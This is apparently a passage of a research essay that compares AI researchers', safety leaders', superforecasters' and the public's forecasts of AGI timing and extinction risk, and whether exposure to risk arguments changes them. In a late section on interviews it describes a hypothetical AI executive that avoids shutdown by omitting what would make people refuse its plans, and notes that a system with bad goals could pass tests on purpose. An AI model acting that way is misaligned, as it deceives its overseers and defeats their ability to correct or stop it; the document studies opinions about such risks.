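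Both gaps are around one standard deviation, which would be large in a bigger sample. But with seven safety researchers, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would have moved their average by 0.57. None of the eight concepts concerned timing. Respondents did not rate how well they knew scaling laws or trends in computing power, the arguments that bear most directly on AGI timelines, so the survey cannot show whether people who know those arguments expect AGI sooner.

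The survey's "timelines" question asks when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field reports that people who see AI as a controllable tool prefer shorter timelines, which means they want AGI soon, not that they expect it soon.

### Thousands of AI authors

The surveys run by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, are far larger and do include questions about dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked their 2,778 respondents how much thought they had given to the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and how much to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 7.6% answered "a great deal" to the first question and 10.3% to the second. How much someone has thought about a subject is a looser measure of familiarity than how well they know its literature, since a person can think about AI for years without reading anything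 on alignment.

Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while those who had thought little or very little gave 5%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is less than twofold and no larger than a difference by region. The median was 10% among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from Europe or North America, and this regional difference probably doesn't reflect more teaching of risk arguments such as instrumental convergence at Asian universities.

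The same paper makes a second comparison, but two tables in its appendix contradict each other on the result. Grace and colleagues had asked all respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave over 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought less, a much larger gap than in the first comparison. The next table puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median must be above 10%.

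The 71% figure is probably the wrong one. About 1,030 of the survey's roughly 2,700 respondents (38%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The two groups in the first table would account for about 1,000 of these, leaving fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 respondents who had thought a moderate amount about the subject. That would be 3% of the middle group, compared with 34% of people who had thought less and 71% of people who had thought more. Until someone recalculates the figures, comparing 9% with 5% is safer.

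The survey asked respondents for arrival dates and how much thought they had given to them, but Grace and colleagues did not publish the dates broken down by amount of thought. That comparison would bear most directly on timelines, and anyone could make it because the anonymised data are public. Grace and colleagues did check two measures of professional standing, years in the field and citation count, and neither had a significant effect on the expected date. However, people who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so any study that compares dates by familiarity would need to account for where respondents studied.

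The survey also showed some respondents a summary of one risk argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a highly advanced AI would carry out people's literal requests even where these differ from what they really want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher can therefore accept that alignment is a real problem without finding it urgent, and still give a low estimate of the risk.

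Researchers were more doubtful about power-seeking. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer fell below even odds. Some of the doubters may never have encountered the argument for instrumental convergence, while others may reject it, as Thorstad does. The survey does not distinguish between these groups.

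AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that expected dates kept moving earlier across the profession. That shift could come from watching AI improve, even if no one had read more about its dangers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different to measure a trend, and wanting to slow down is not a forecast. Still, it is harder now to treat worry about AI as limited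 to people who have spent years in the safety community.

### People who know the arguments well

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders and other prominent thinkers due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Nobody tested how well they knew the risk arguments, but people in these positions can be expected to know them thoroughly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

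That date is hard to compare with the AI researchers' dates because the questions differed. The leaders' question defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition falls between the two in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because it concerns whole jobs, like full automation of labor, but leaves out the hardest tenth. The leaders were also asked for a year, whereas half of the AI researchers were asked for probabilities by fixed years, which produces much later dates.

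| AI researchers' 2023 forecast | Even odds by | Years after the leaders' 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, both wordings combined | 2047 | 14 |
| High-level machine intelligence, asked for a year | 2040 | 7 |
| Full automation of labor, both wordings combined | 2116 | 83 |

How the answers are combined also matters. The leaders' forecast of 2033 is the median of 59 individual dates, while the AI researchers' forecasts come from averaging everyone's probability curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that using medians instead of averages changes the 2023 result a great deal, although the analyst had very little confidence that medians were better.

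The leaders also answered 28 months later, and AI had advanced quickly in that time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, AI researchers moved up their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years. If that date moved up by even half as much before February 2026, the seven-year gap would almost disappear. The Metaculus forecast for AGI in early 2026 was also about 2033, though its criteria were easier to meet. I would not conclude from these surveys that safety leaders expected AGI much sooner than other well-informed people did at the same time.

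The gap in risk estimates is more reliable. The leaders' 25% is five times the researchers' median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. The leaders' question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and some respondents were unsure what counted as disempowerment. These issues probably account for some of the gap, but their effect would have to be large to explain all of it.

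The leaders also disagreed far more about risk than about dates. Half of them placed AGI between 2031 and 2036, while the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Evidently, people who know the arguments well can still reach very different conclusions about the danger. Their closeness on dates is harder to interpret, because they read one another's work and may have influenced each other's dates. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25.

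### From correlation to cause

Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. But selection alone could produce the same data, as in the example of 1,000 researchers who never changed their minds. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that people in their own comparison may think a lot about AI because it worries them.

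Even if the whole −0.23 correlation were causal, going from never having heard of instrumental convergence to knowing it well would move a person only about 0.8 points on the five-point scale toward disagreeing that the risks are overstated. That is less than half of the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics.

A single self-rating is a crude measure of what someone knows, and crude measures make correlations look weaker than they are. If both ratings were only 60% reliable, the underlying correlation would be about −0.38, and familiarity would account for about 15% of the variation. That would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained, and better measurement would not rule out selection.

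Selection could also produce a group almost as worried as the safety leaders. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction within 100 years, the mean answer was about 14%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. If the other 59% averaged 3% or 4%, the more worried 41% must have averaged nearly 30%, not far below the leaders' mean of 34%. An organiser could therefore have assembled such a group by inviting only the more worried 41%, without giving them anything to read.

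The leaders' dates may also reflect selection. When the organisers published the results, one commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to pursue a career in AI safety. Another objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos to read beforehand. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that many would already have thought about the questions.

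A survey could separate these explanations somewhat better by asking when respondents first came across the arguments and how worried they were before that, although people's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable. Random assignment avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned short readings in the same survey, and they barely changed respondents' views.

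## Experts, superforecasters and the public on one panel

The AI researchers and the safety leaders answered different questions 28 months apart, so part of the difference between their forecasts may be unrelated to how well they know the risk arguments. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) largely avoids this problem because the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run it since June 2025, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public the same questions at the same time.

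### Who is on the panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Not everyone answers every survey; LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the second.

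The organisers recruited the public sample through an online research platform, inviting about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the Institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. Too few older Republicans and too few people without a college degree responded, so the organisers recruited more of both. They then weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party using raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the US population on all of them.

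Weighting can make a sample resemble the country in age or income, but not in its interest in forecasting. People who stayed with a forecasting project for weeks have probably had more practice with probabilities than most Americans. The panel may therefore understate the gap between a typical person's forecasts and those of experts.

About once a month, the organisers run a survey of five or six questions, and they plan to continue for at least three years. They give respondents background information on each question and any available data on past trends. On each of the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. Some of the gap between groups could therefore reflect differences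 in effort. The organisers removed 35 public respondents and two experts who had answered very quickly and written almost nothing.

The organisers also recorded whether experts had ties to effective altruism, which is loosely related to familiarity with the risk arguments. About 28% of the experts who responded had such ties, compared with 14% of those invited, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety or existential risk. Reducing this group's weight to match its share of the invitations did not meaningfully change the results. If nearly all its members had expected faster progress than the other experts did, the reweighting would have noticeably lowered the medians. However, the first three surveys were about AI's abilities, uses and effects, not about catastrophe, where we expect the risk arguments to matter most.

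### Forecasts of timing

Forecasting Research reports the results of the eighth survey, which covered timelines and ran in April and May 2026. The ninth survey, which ran in May and June, covered risk. The table gives medians, except in the rows on impact and on positive views.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
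| Year AI first completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Change over nine months in AI's expected impact by 2040 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

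The AGI dates for experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, a much smaller gap than the experts' own uncertainty. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. For a forecaster with the experts' median views, the overall chance of AGI would therefore be 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

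Experts, superforecasters and the public nearly agreed on the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete at the end of 2026, but the public expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks much later, in 2037. If task length doubled every seven months, METR's earlier estimate of the trend, AI would go from three hours to eight in about ten months. Even linear growth at the pace implied by the public's own 2026 forecast would reach eight hours in 2029, so progress would have to slow sharply for AI to take until 2037. Some members of the public may expect that slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

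Of these questions, the panel had previously answered only the one about AI's impact. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

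Superforecasters therefore closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public fell further behind both. Individual forecasts moved more than these changes in the mean suggest, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one. The scale measures neither timelines nor risk directly, since a technology can transform society for better or worse.

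Superforecasters also seem to have moved on other questions. In the 2025 surveys, they expected less progress than experts in 26% of comparable forecasts and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. Their median forecast was that self-driving cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 20% for experts. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected both AGI and eight-hour software tasks slightly earlier than experts did. The questions differ, so this does not prove that superforecasters changed their minds, but their answers to the repeated question about impact also suggest that they did.

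### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a major harm event as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event more likely than not by 2050, while the public gave it about a one-in-three chance. Assuming it happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

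This is a low threshold compared with existential catastrophe, and an AI error that crashed one airliner could meet it. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by accidents or attacks involving military AI. None of these requires an AI with goals of its own, so a forecaster can give a 70% chance of major harm without having come across the argument for instrumental convergence.

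The panel also estimated the chance of a far larger disaster, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The experts gave higher estimates when the organisers told them to assume rapid AI progress.

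Nearly any catastrophe of this kind would also count as a major harm event, so dividing 2% by 62% gives a rough chance of 3% that, if AI causes major harm by 2050, at least one disaster kills a tenth of humanity. This number may be low partly because some experts, in their written explanations, expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything so large could happen. Those who know the risk arguments well also disagree about this question of whether people can correct AI systems in time.

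Members of the public were the least likely to expect AI to be good for the country, yet they gave the lowest chance of a major harm event, so their answers don't suggest that knowing less about AI simply makes people less worried. Their concerns seem to be partly about everyday life. Two-thirds expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% expected the same for making difficult decisions. These concerns are compatible with doubting that AI will kill 50 people in one event.

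### What might explain the public's forecasts

The public might know less about AI progress or the risk arguments, or have more trouble turning beliefs into numbers. LEAP's organisers recorded the experts' education, experience and employers, and the public's demographics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes no test of what respondents knew about AI or its dangers, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

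Respondents explain their forecasts in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, more than half of them from the public. The organisers' published analysis mostly compares experts who gave high forecasts with experts who gave low ones, rather than experts with the public. For example, many experts who expected AI to do well on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, pointed to AI's recent gains on it, while many who expected less thought the fastest gains were over. Both groups seem to have known about the trend but disagreed about whether it would continue.

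Another question was whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Optimists most often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Pessimists generally didn't mention it. Some may not have heard about it, and others may have thought it wasn't worth discussing, as a few said. Explanations can therefore reveal only some of the arguments a forecaster knows. Even so, counting how often each group mentioned, say, AI systems resisting shutdown would show more about the gap between the public and the other groups than group medians can.

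**Knowledge of AI progress.** Missing facts about the current state of AI can explain only part of the gap, because the organisers supplied many of those facts. Everyone who forecast FrontierMath scores saw that the best system had solved 19% of the problems. Even so, the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The public also saw such data in repeated surveys over nine months and hardly changed its view of AI's impact, although we don't know how closely people read the data.

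Technical training does not seem to explain the differences between the groups either. The organisers made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists who study AI do not appear to make very different forecasts from the people who build it, though each of these groups was fairly small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

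In 2026, superforecasters did not give later dates than experts, even though the organisers chose them for accuracy, not for knowledge of AI. This suggests that a lack of professional expertise does not explain the public's later dates. Superforecasters may have learned what they needed by following the news or spending longer on each question. The Institute also found some of them through its own network, so some may have learned about AI and its risks on earlier projects.

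The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth survey, which collected forecasts of AI's benefits under slow and rapid progress in June and July 2026. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public expected a smaller difference. So the public may doubt that very capable AI would change the world as much as experts think, as well as doubting that AI will improve quickly. Superforecasters also expected a smaller difference than experts did, so this doubt need not come from ignorance. Many forecasters pointed out that poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high.

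Some members of the public had made forecasts in other studies, so the organisers could check whether the more accurate forecasters answered differently about AI. They did on a few questions, but the correlations were weak (between −0.2 and 0.27). More accurate members expected more investment in AI and wider use of AI companions, but less progress on self-driving cars and drug discovery. The public's long-range forecasts on those last two questions were already lower than the experts', so counting only its more accurate forecasters would probably have widened the gap.

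People who are unsure sometimes answer 50%, but this cannot explain why the public's median for the major harm event was as low as 35%. Many such answers would have pulled the median up towards 50%, closer to the experts' 62%.

Some signs suggest that the public found small quantities difficult to forecast. Its median forecast for the share of new-drug sales coming from drugs discovered with AI was 2.5% for 2027, above the experts' 1.6%, but 15% for 2040, well below the experts' 25%. If these forecasts were errors, both could come from not knowing the starting share or how fast it can grow. But the public did not seem unusually confident. On self-driving cars, the typical member of the public gave a middle range of 5% to 20% and the typical expert gave 8% to 35%, so the top of each range was about four times the bottom.

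The 27-point gap between experts and the public on major harm could come partly from their different timelines. The public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks seven years later than experts did. If the public shared the experts' view of the danger but expected everything to happen seven years later, its forecast for 2050 would equal the experts' forecast for 2043. Experts gave a 62% chance of major harm by 2050 and half that by 2035, so their forecast for 2043 would be about 48%. The delay would therefore explain roughly half of the gap.

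The other half would need a different explanation. Arguments about alignment and instrumental convergence are not an obvious candidate, since most of the events forecasters had in mind were accidents and cyberattacks. The public may know less about how companies and armies already use AI, or may trust them more to use it carefully. The arguments about alignment and instrumental convergence should matter much more for forecasts of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. To look for their effect, the Institute could compare those forecasts between experts who have ties to effective altruism or AI safety and other experts. Selection would still be a problem, but the questions and dates would at least be identical for both groups.

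### How wording changes the answers

In the eighth survey, respondents forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will arrive, as Forecasting Research explains. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks experts will spend five years arguing about whether it counts should answer 2045. The Institute's summary also contains two definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote sets a higher one, referring to the first year a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

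Experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so its wording is unlikely to explain the small difference between their answers. The wording matters more in comparisons of LEAP's 2050 with the safety leaders' 2033. Part of that 17-year gap could come from the panel's need to agree, the definitions, and the assumption that AGI comes before 2100.

An item in the first survey caused more confusion. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and that 90% of the panel would choose that description if it happened and 10% if it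 did not. She should predict a share of 18% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), nearly twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

The Institute corrected the paper after outside critics pointed this out. The design was sensible, because it let the Institute later score people's predictions about the panel's votes. But nobody knows how many respondents realized they were predicting votes. At least one superforecaster later admitted giving a probability instead, and members of the public may have made the same mistake more often because they had less practice. The Institute had already dropped an item about AI in schools because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways.

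On the rapid-progress item, the public seemed to expect faster progress than experts, with an average of 26% against 23%. Someone with no idea how to divide 100% among three options might give each about 33%. If three in ten of the public had done this and the rest had answered as experts did on average, the public's average would have been 26%. This three-point difference on a confusing item is therefore weak evidence that the public expects rapid progress.

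The format of the answer can matter a great deal when the event is rare. In an experiment connected with the Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower. By comparison, the safety leaders' median risk estimate was five times the AI researchers'.

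The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it does not show which mattered more. It also does not show which answer was closer to what people believed. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, while someone who has just read about one-in-a-million events may write a tiny number because of those examples. In the tournament itself, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. But in a 2023 YouGov poll that offered verbal answers and set no deadline, 44% of respondents said AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race.

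This problem affects LEAP's forecasts of major harm less, because they fall between 35% and 70%, where percentages work well. The answer format can matter a great deal for chances as low as the experts' 0.3% and 2% for a global catastrophe. Asking both the experts and the public for percentages and again for odds, with the same examples, would show whether the same group gives the higher estimate of catastrophe in both formats.

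## What happens to estimates after people read or hear the arguments

Several studies have recorded people's forecasts before and after they read or heard the risk arguments. These studies give better evidence of how the arguments change a person's forecast than comparisons between experts and the public, which cannot show individual change. However, only a few randomly assigned what people read, and hardly any included questions about AI timelines.

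### Five minutes of reading

Field ran a small randomized experiment within the survey of AI experts. Respondents rated the nine statements about AI, spent less than five minutes reading one of four texts, and rated the statements again. The first text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. The second was by the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose influential warning about technology is mostly about fields other than AI. The third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, vividly describes how AI might develop over the next few years. The fourth, a control, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

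Of the 111 respondents, 87 continued the survey after the reading. They became slightly less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to think researchers should be concerned about them, but these changes could be due to chance. Responses to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and the *Wired* article were similar.

With about 22 readers per text, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. If each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the three warnings together would have had to move readers about half a point further than the control did for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed an effect of 0.3 points, almost a fifth of the gap between safety researchers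 and academics, about two times in three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that five minutes of reading does not turn skeptics into worried people, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

Field interprets the result as a sign of settled worldviews, and some of the readers' comments fit that. One compared the text to Ray Kurzweil's old extrapolations from computer chips to human-level intelligence, and added that many essays had already explained what was wrong with them. Another objected to predicting the future from trends, joking that he would be a very rich investor if that worked. A third dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These readers seem to have already heard and rejected such arguments, so a longer text of the same kind might not have moved them either. Field published only a selection of the comments, so we can't tell from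 them how common such readers were.

### Arguments with and without objections

Most of the public has had less chance to form settled views, but a short text does not seem to change their estimates much either. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024), Katja Grace, the lead author of the large AI Impacts survey, describes a poll of about 570 Americans that she ran with Nathan Young. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, saw one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

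In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and estimates averaged 24%. If the arguments had no effect, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in fifteen. Estimates entered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

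One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that Grace and Young presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, though it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three least effective arguments at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. People's ratings of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it changed their forecast.

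Adding counterarguments had a larger effect than any of this. In an earlier round with 40 people, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. But a survey that includes counterarguments without replies is also incomplete, since people worried about AI risk have replies to many of them. A commenter proposed adding those replies in a future survey.

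The argument from expert opinion, which told people that experts gave substantial credence (for example, 5%) to human extinction, raised estimates the least. Another commenter suggested that it pulled people down towards the experts' figure. That would be reasonable for anyone who trusts experts, because the median respondent's estimate was 11%. People who lack background knowledge can be too worried as well as not worried enough.

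A public debate also moved its audience slightly towards skepticism. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the start, but LeCun and Mitchell gained 4% of the vote by the end, according to the technology blog Global Nerdy. The audience voted for a side rather than giving probabilities, so the result might not reflect a change as large as a drop from 90% to 60% in someone's estimate.

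Other experiments measured concern, which can rise without any change in a person's forecast. In surveys described in *AI X-risk in the News*, people rated their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item. An item from *The Economist* raised ratings by more than 2.5 points. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed AI headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments and found much more concern about immediate harms than about existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing the public, while jobs and children were the strongest.

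### A talk at Harvard

An hour with a committed advocate produced larger shifts. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why he thinks advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. After the talk, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and the AI safety community. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier systems to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

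*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys that attendees took before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that the companies developing it proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

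| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only one attendee had heard nothing at all about the subject, so even the newcomers in the table knew something about it.

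Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had the most to learn. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to update when they hear it again, so we would expect small changes among the well-informed whether the argument is good or bad. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

But newcomers' estimates moved away from those of people who already knew the arguments, whereas simply catching up should have brought them closer. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments did not significantly predict estimates. Afterwards, less familiar attendees gave higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). If every group started near the overall average, newcomers finished a little above 60% and self-described experts a little below 50%. The experts may have known objections that newcomers had not yet heard, in which case more reading might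 lower the newcomers' estimates again. The decline among experts is very weak evidence, since only two of them changed their answers.

Social pressure could produce the same pattern. The polling was anonymous, but attendees had just spent an hour listening to an author argue that AI will probably kill everyone, and some may have felt they ought to report a higher number. People without a settled view would be easiest to sway.

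The pattern could also come from the timing of the familiarity question, which Kestin and Soares asked only after the event. People whose minds Soares had just changed might decide that they had known only a little beforehand, while people he hadn't persuaded might remember that they had already heard all the arguments. Asking the question at the start would have avoided this problem.

The study had no control group, and Kestin and Soares report no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. If all 40 kept their original estimates, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey was about 4 points rather than 6.

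The audience was unusually worried before Soares spoke. In the first survey, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average risk estimate was already 34 points higher than the AI researchers' average of 16% on a similar question in 2023, and the event added another 6 points. Some of the 34-point gap is probably due to the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, the answer format and two years of AI progress, but the audience's estimates seem to have depended much more on who chose to attend than on what they heard.

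The newcomers' shift from 50% to 62% also requires only modest evidence, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Applied to the AI researchers' median of 5%, the same ratio would give about 8%, far below the safety leaders' 25%. One evening is also far shorter than the later eight-week debate between forecasters.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

People who attend a talk about extinction have already shown an interest in it. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recruited a group less selected for that interest by emailing AI researchers about a study of how they saw the future of their field. The email asked about the benefits and risks of AI but, according to Gates, did not mention AI safety. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found all but five of them among people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning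 conferences.

Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates used this example to introduce the alignment problem, asked whether the argument was valid, and then extended the example to instrumental convergence. In the extended version, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs humans to approve a plan from a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse.

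Of the 95 researchers who discussed the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who discussed the second. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) lists the most common reasons for rejecting each argument. Researchers who objected to the first said that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch problems before release, that nobody would design such a dangerous objective, or that alignment did not need to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Those who objected to the second mostly said that designers would choose a better objective or that humans and other AI systems would provide oversight.

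Some of these replies may come from people who don't know the relevant arguments. For example, a researcher who relies on testing may not have heard Carlsmith's point that a system with bad goals could pass its tests on purpose. Other objections, such as that developers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work, are harder to answer with an argument. Whether they will depends on how hard the problem is and how careful they are, and people who know the literature disagree about both.

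Most of the researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had were a little more likely to accept the first argument, at roughly 62% compared with 54% of the others. A short explanation was therefore enough to persuade about half of the newcomers. But accepting an argument as valid does not imply a high estimate of the risk. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Gates did not ask for a probability of catastrophe before and after presenting the arguments, so the interviews cannot show how far anyone's estimate moved.

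Of the 58 researchers who were asked, 24 (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 did, the share among all 97 would be 25%.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. In their replies, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed or in what direction. Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded later, or the interview may have given them better reasons for doubt.

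The newcomers may have changed more, as at Harvard. Almost everyone who reported doing something new at work had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. But this is based on only 12 people, and Shermohammed and Gates looked at so many correlations that some would appear by chance.

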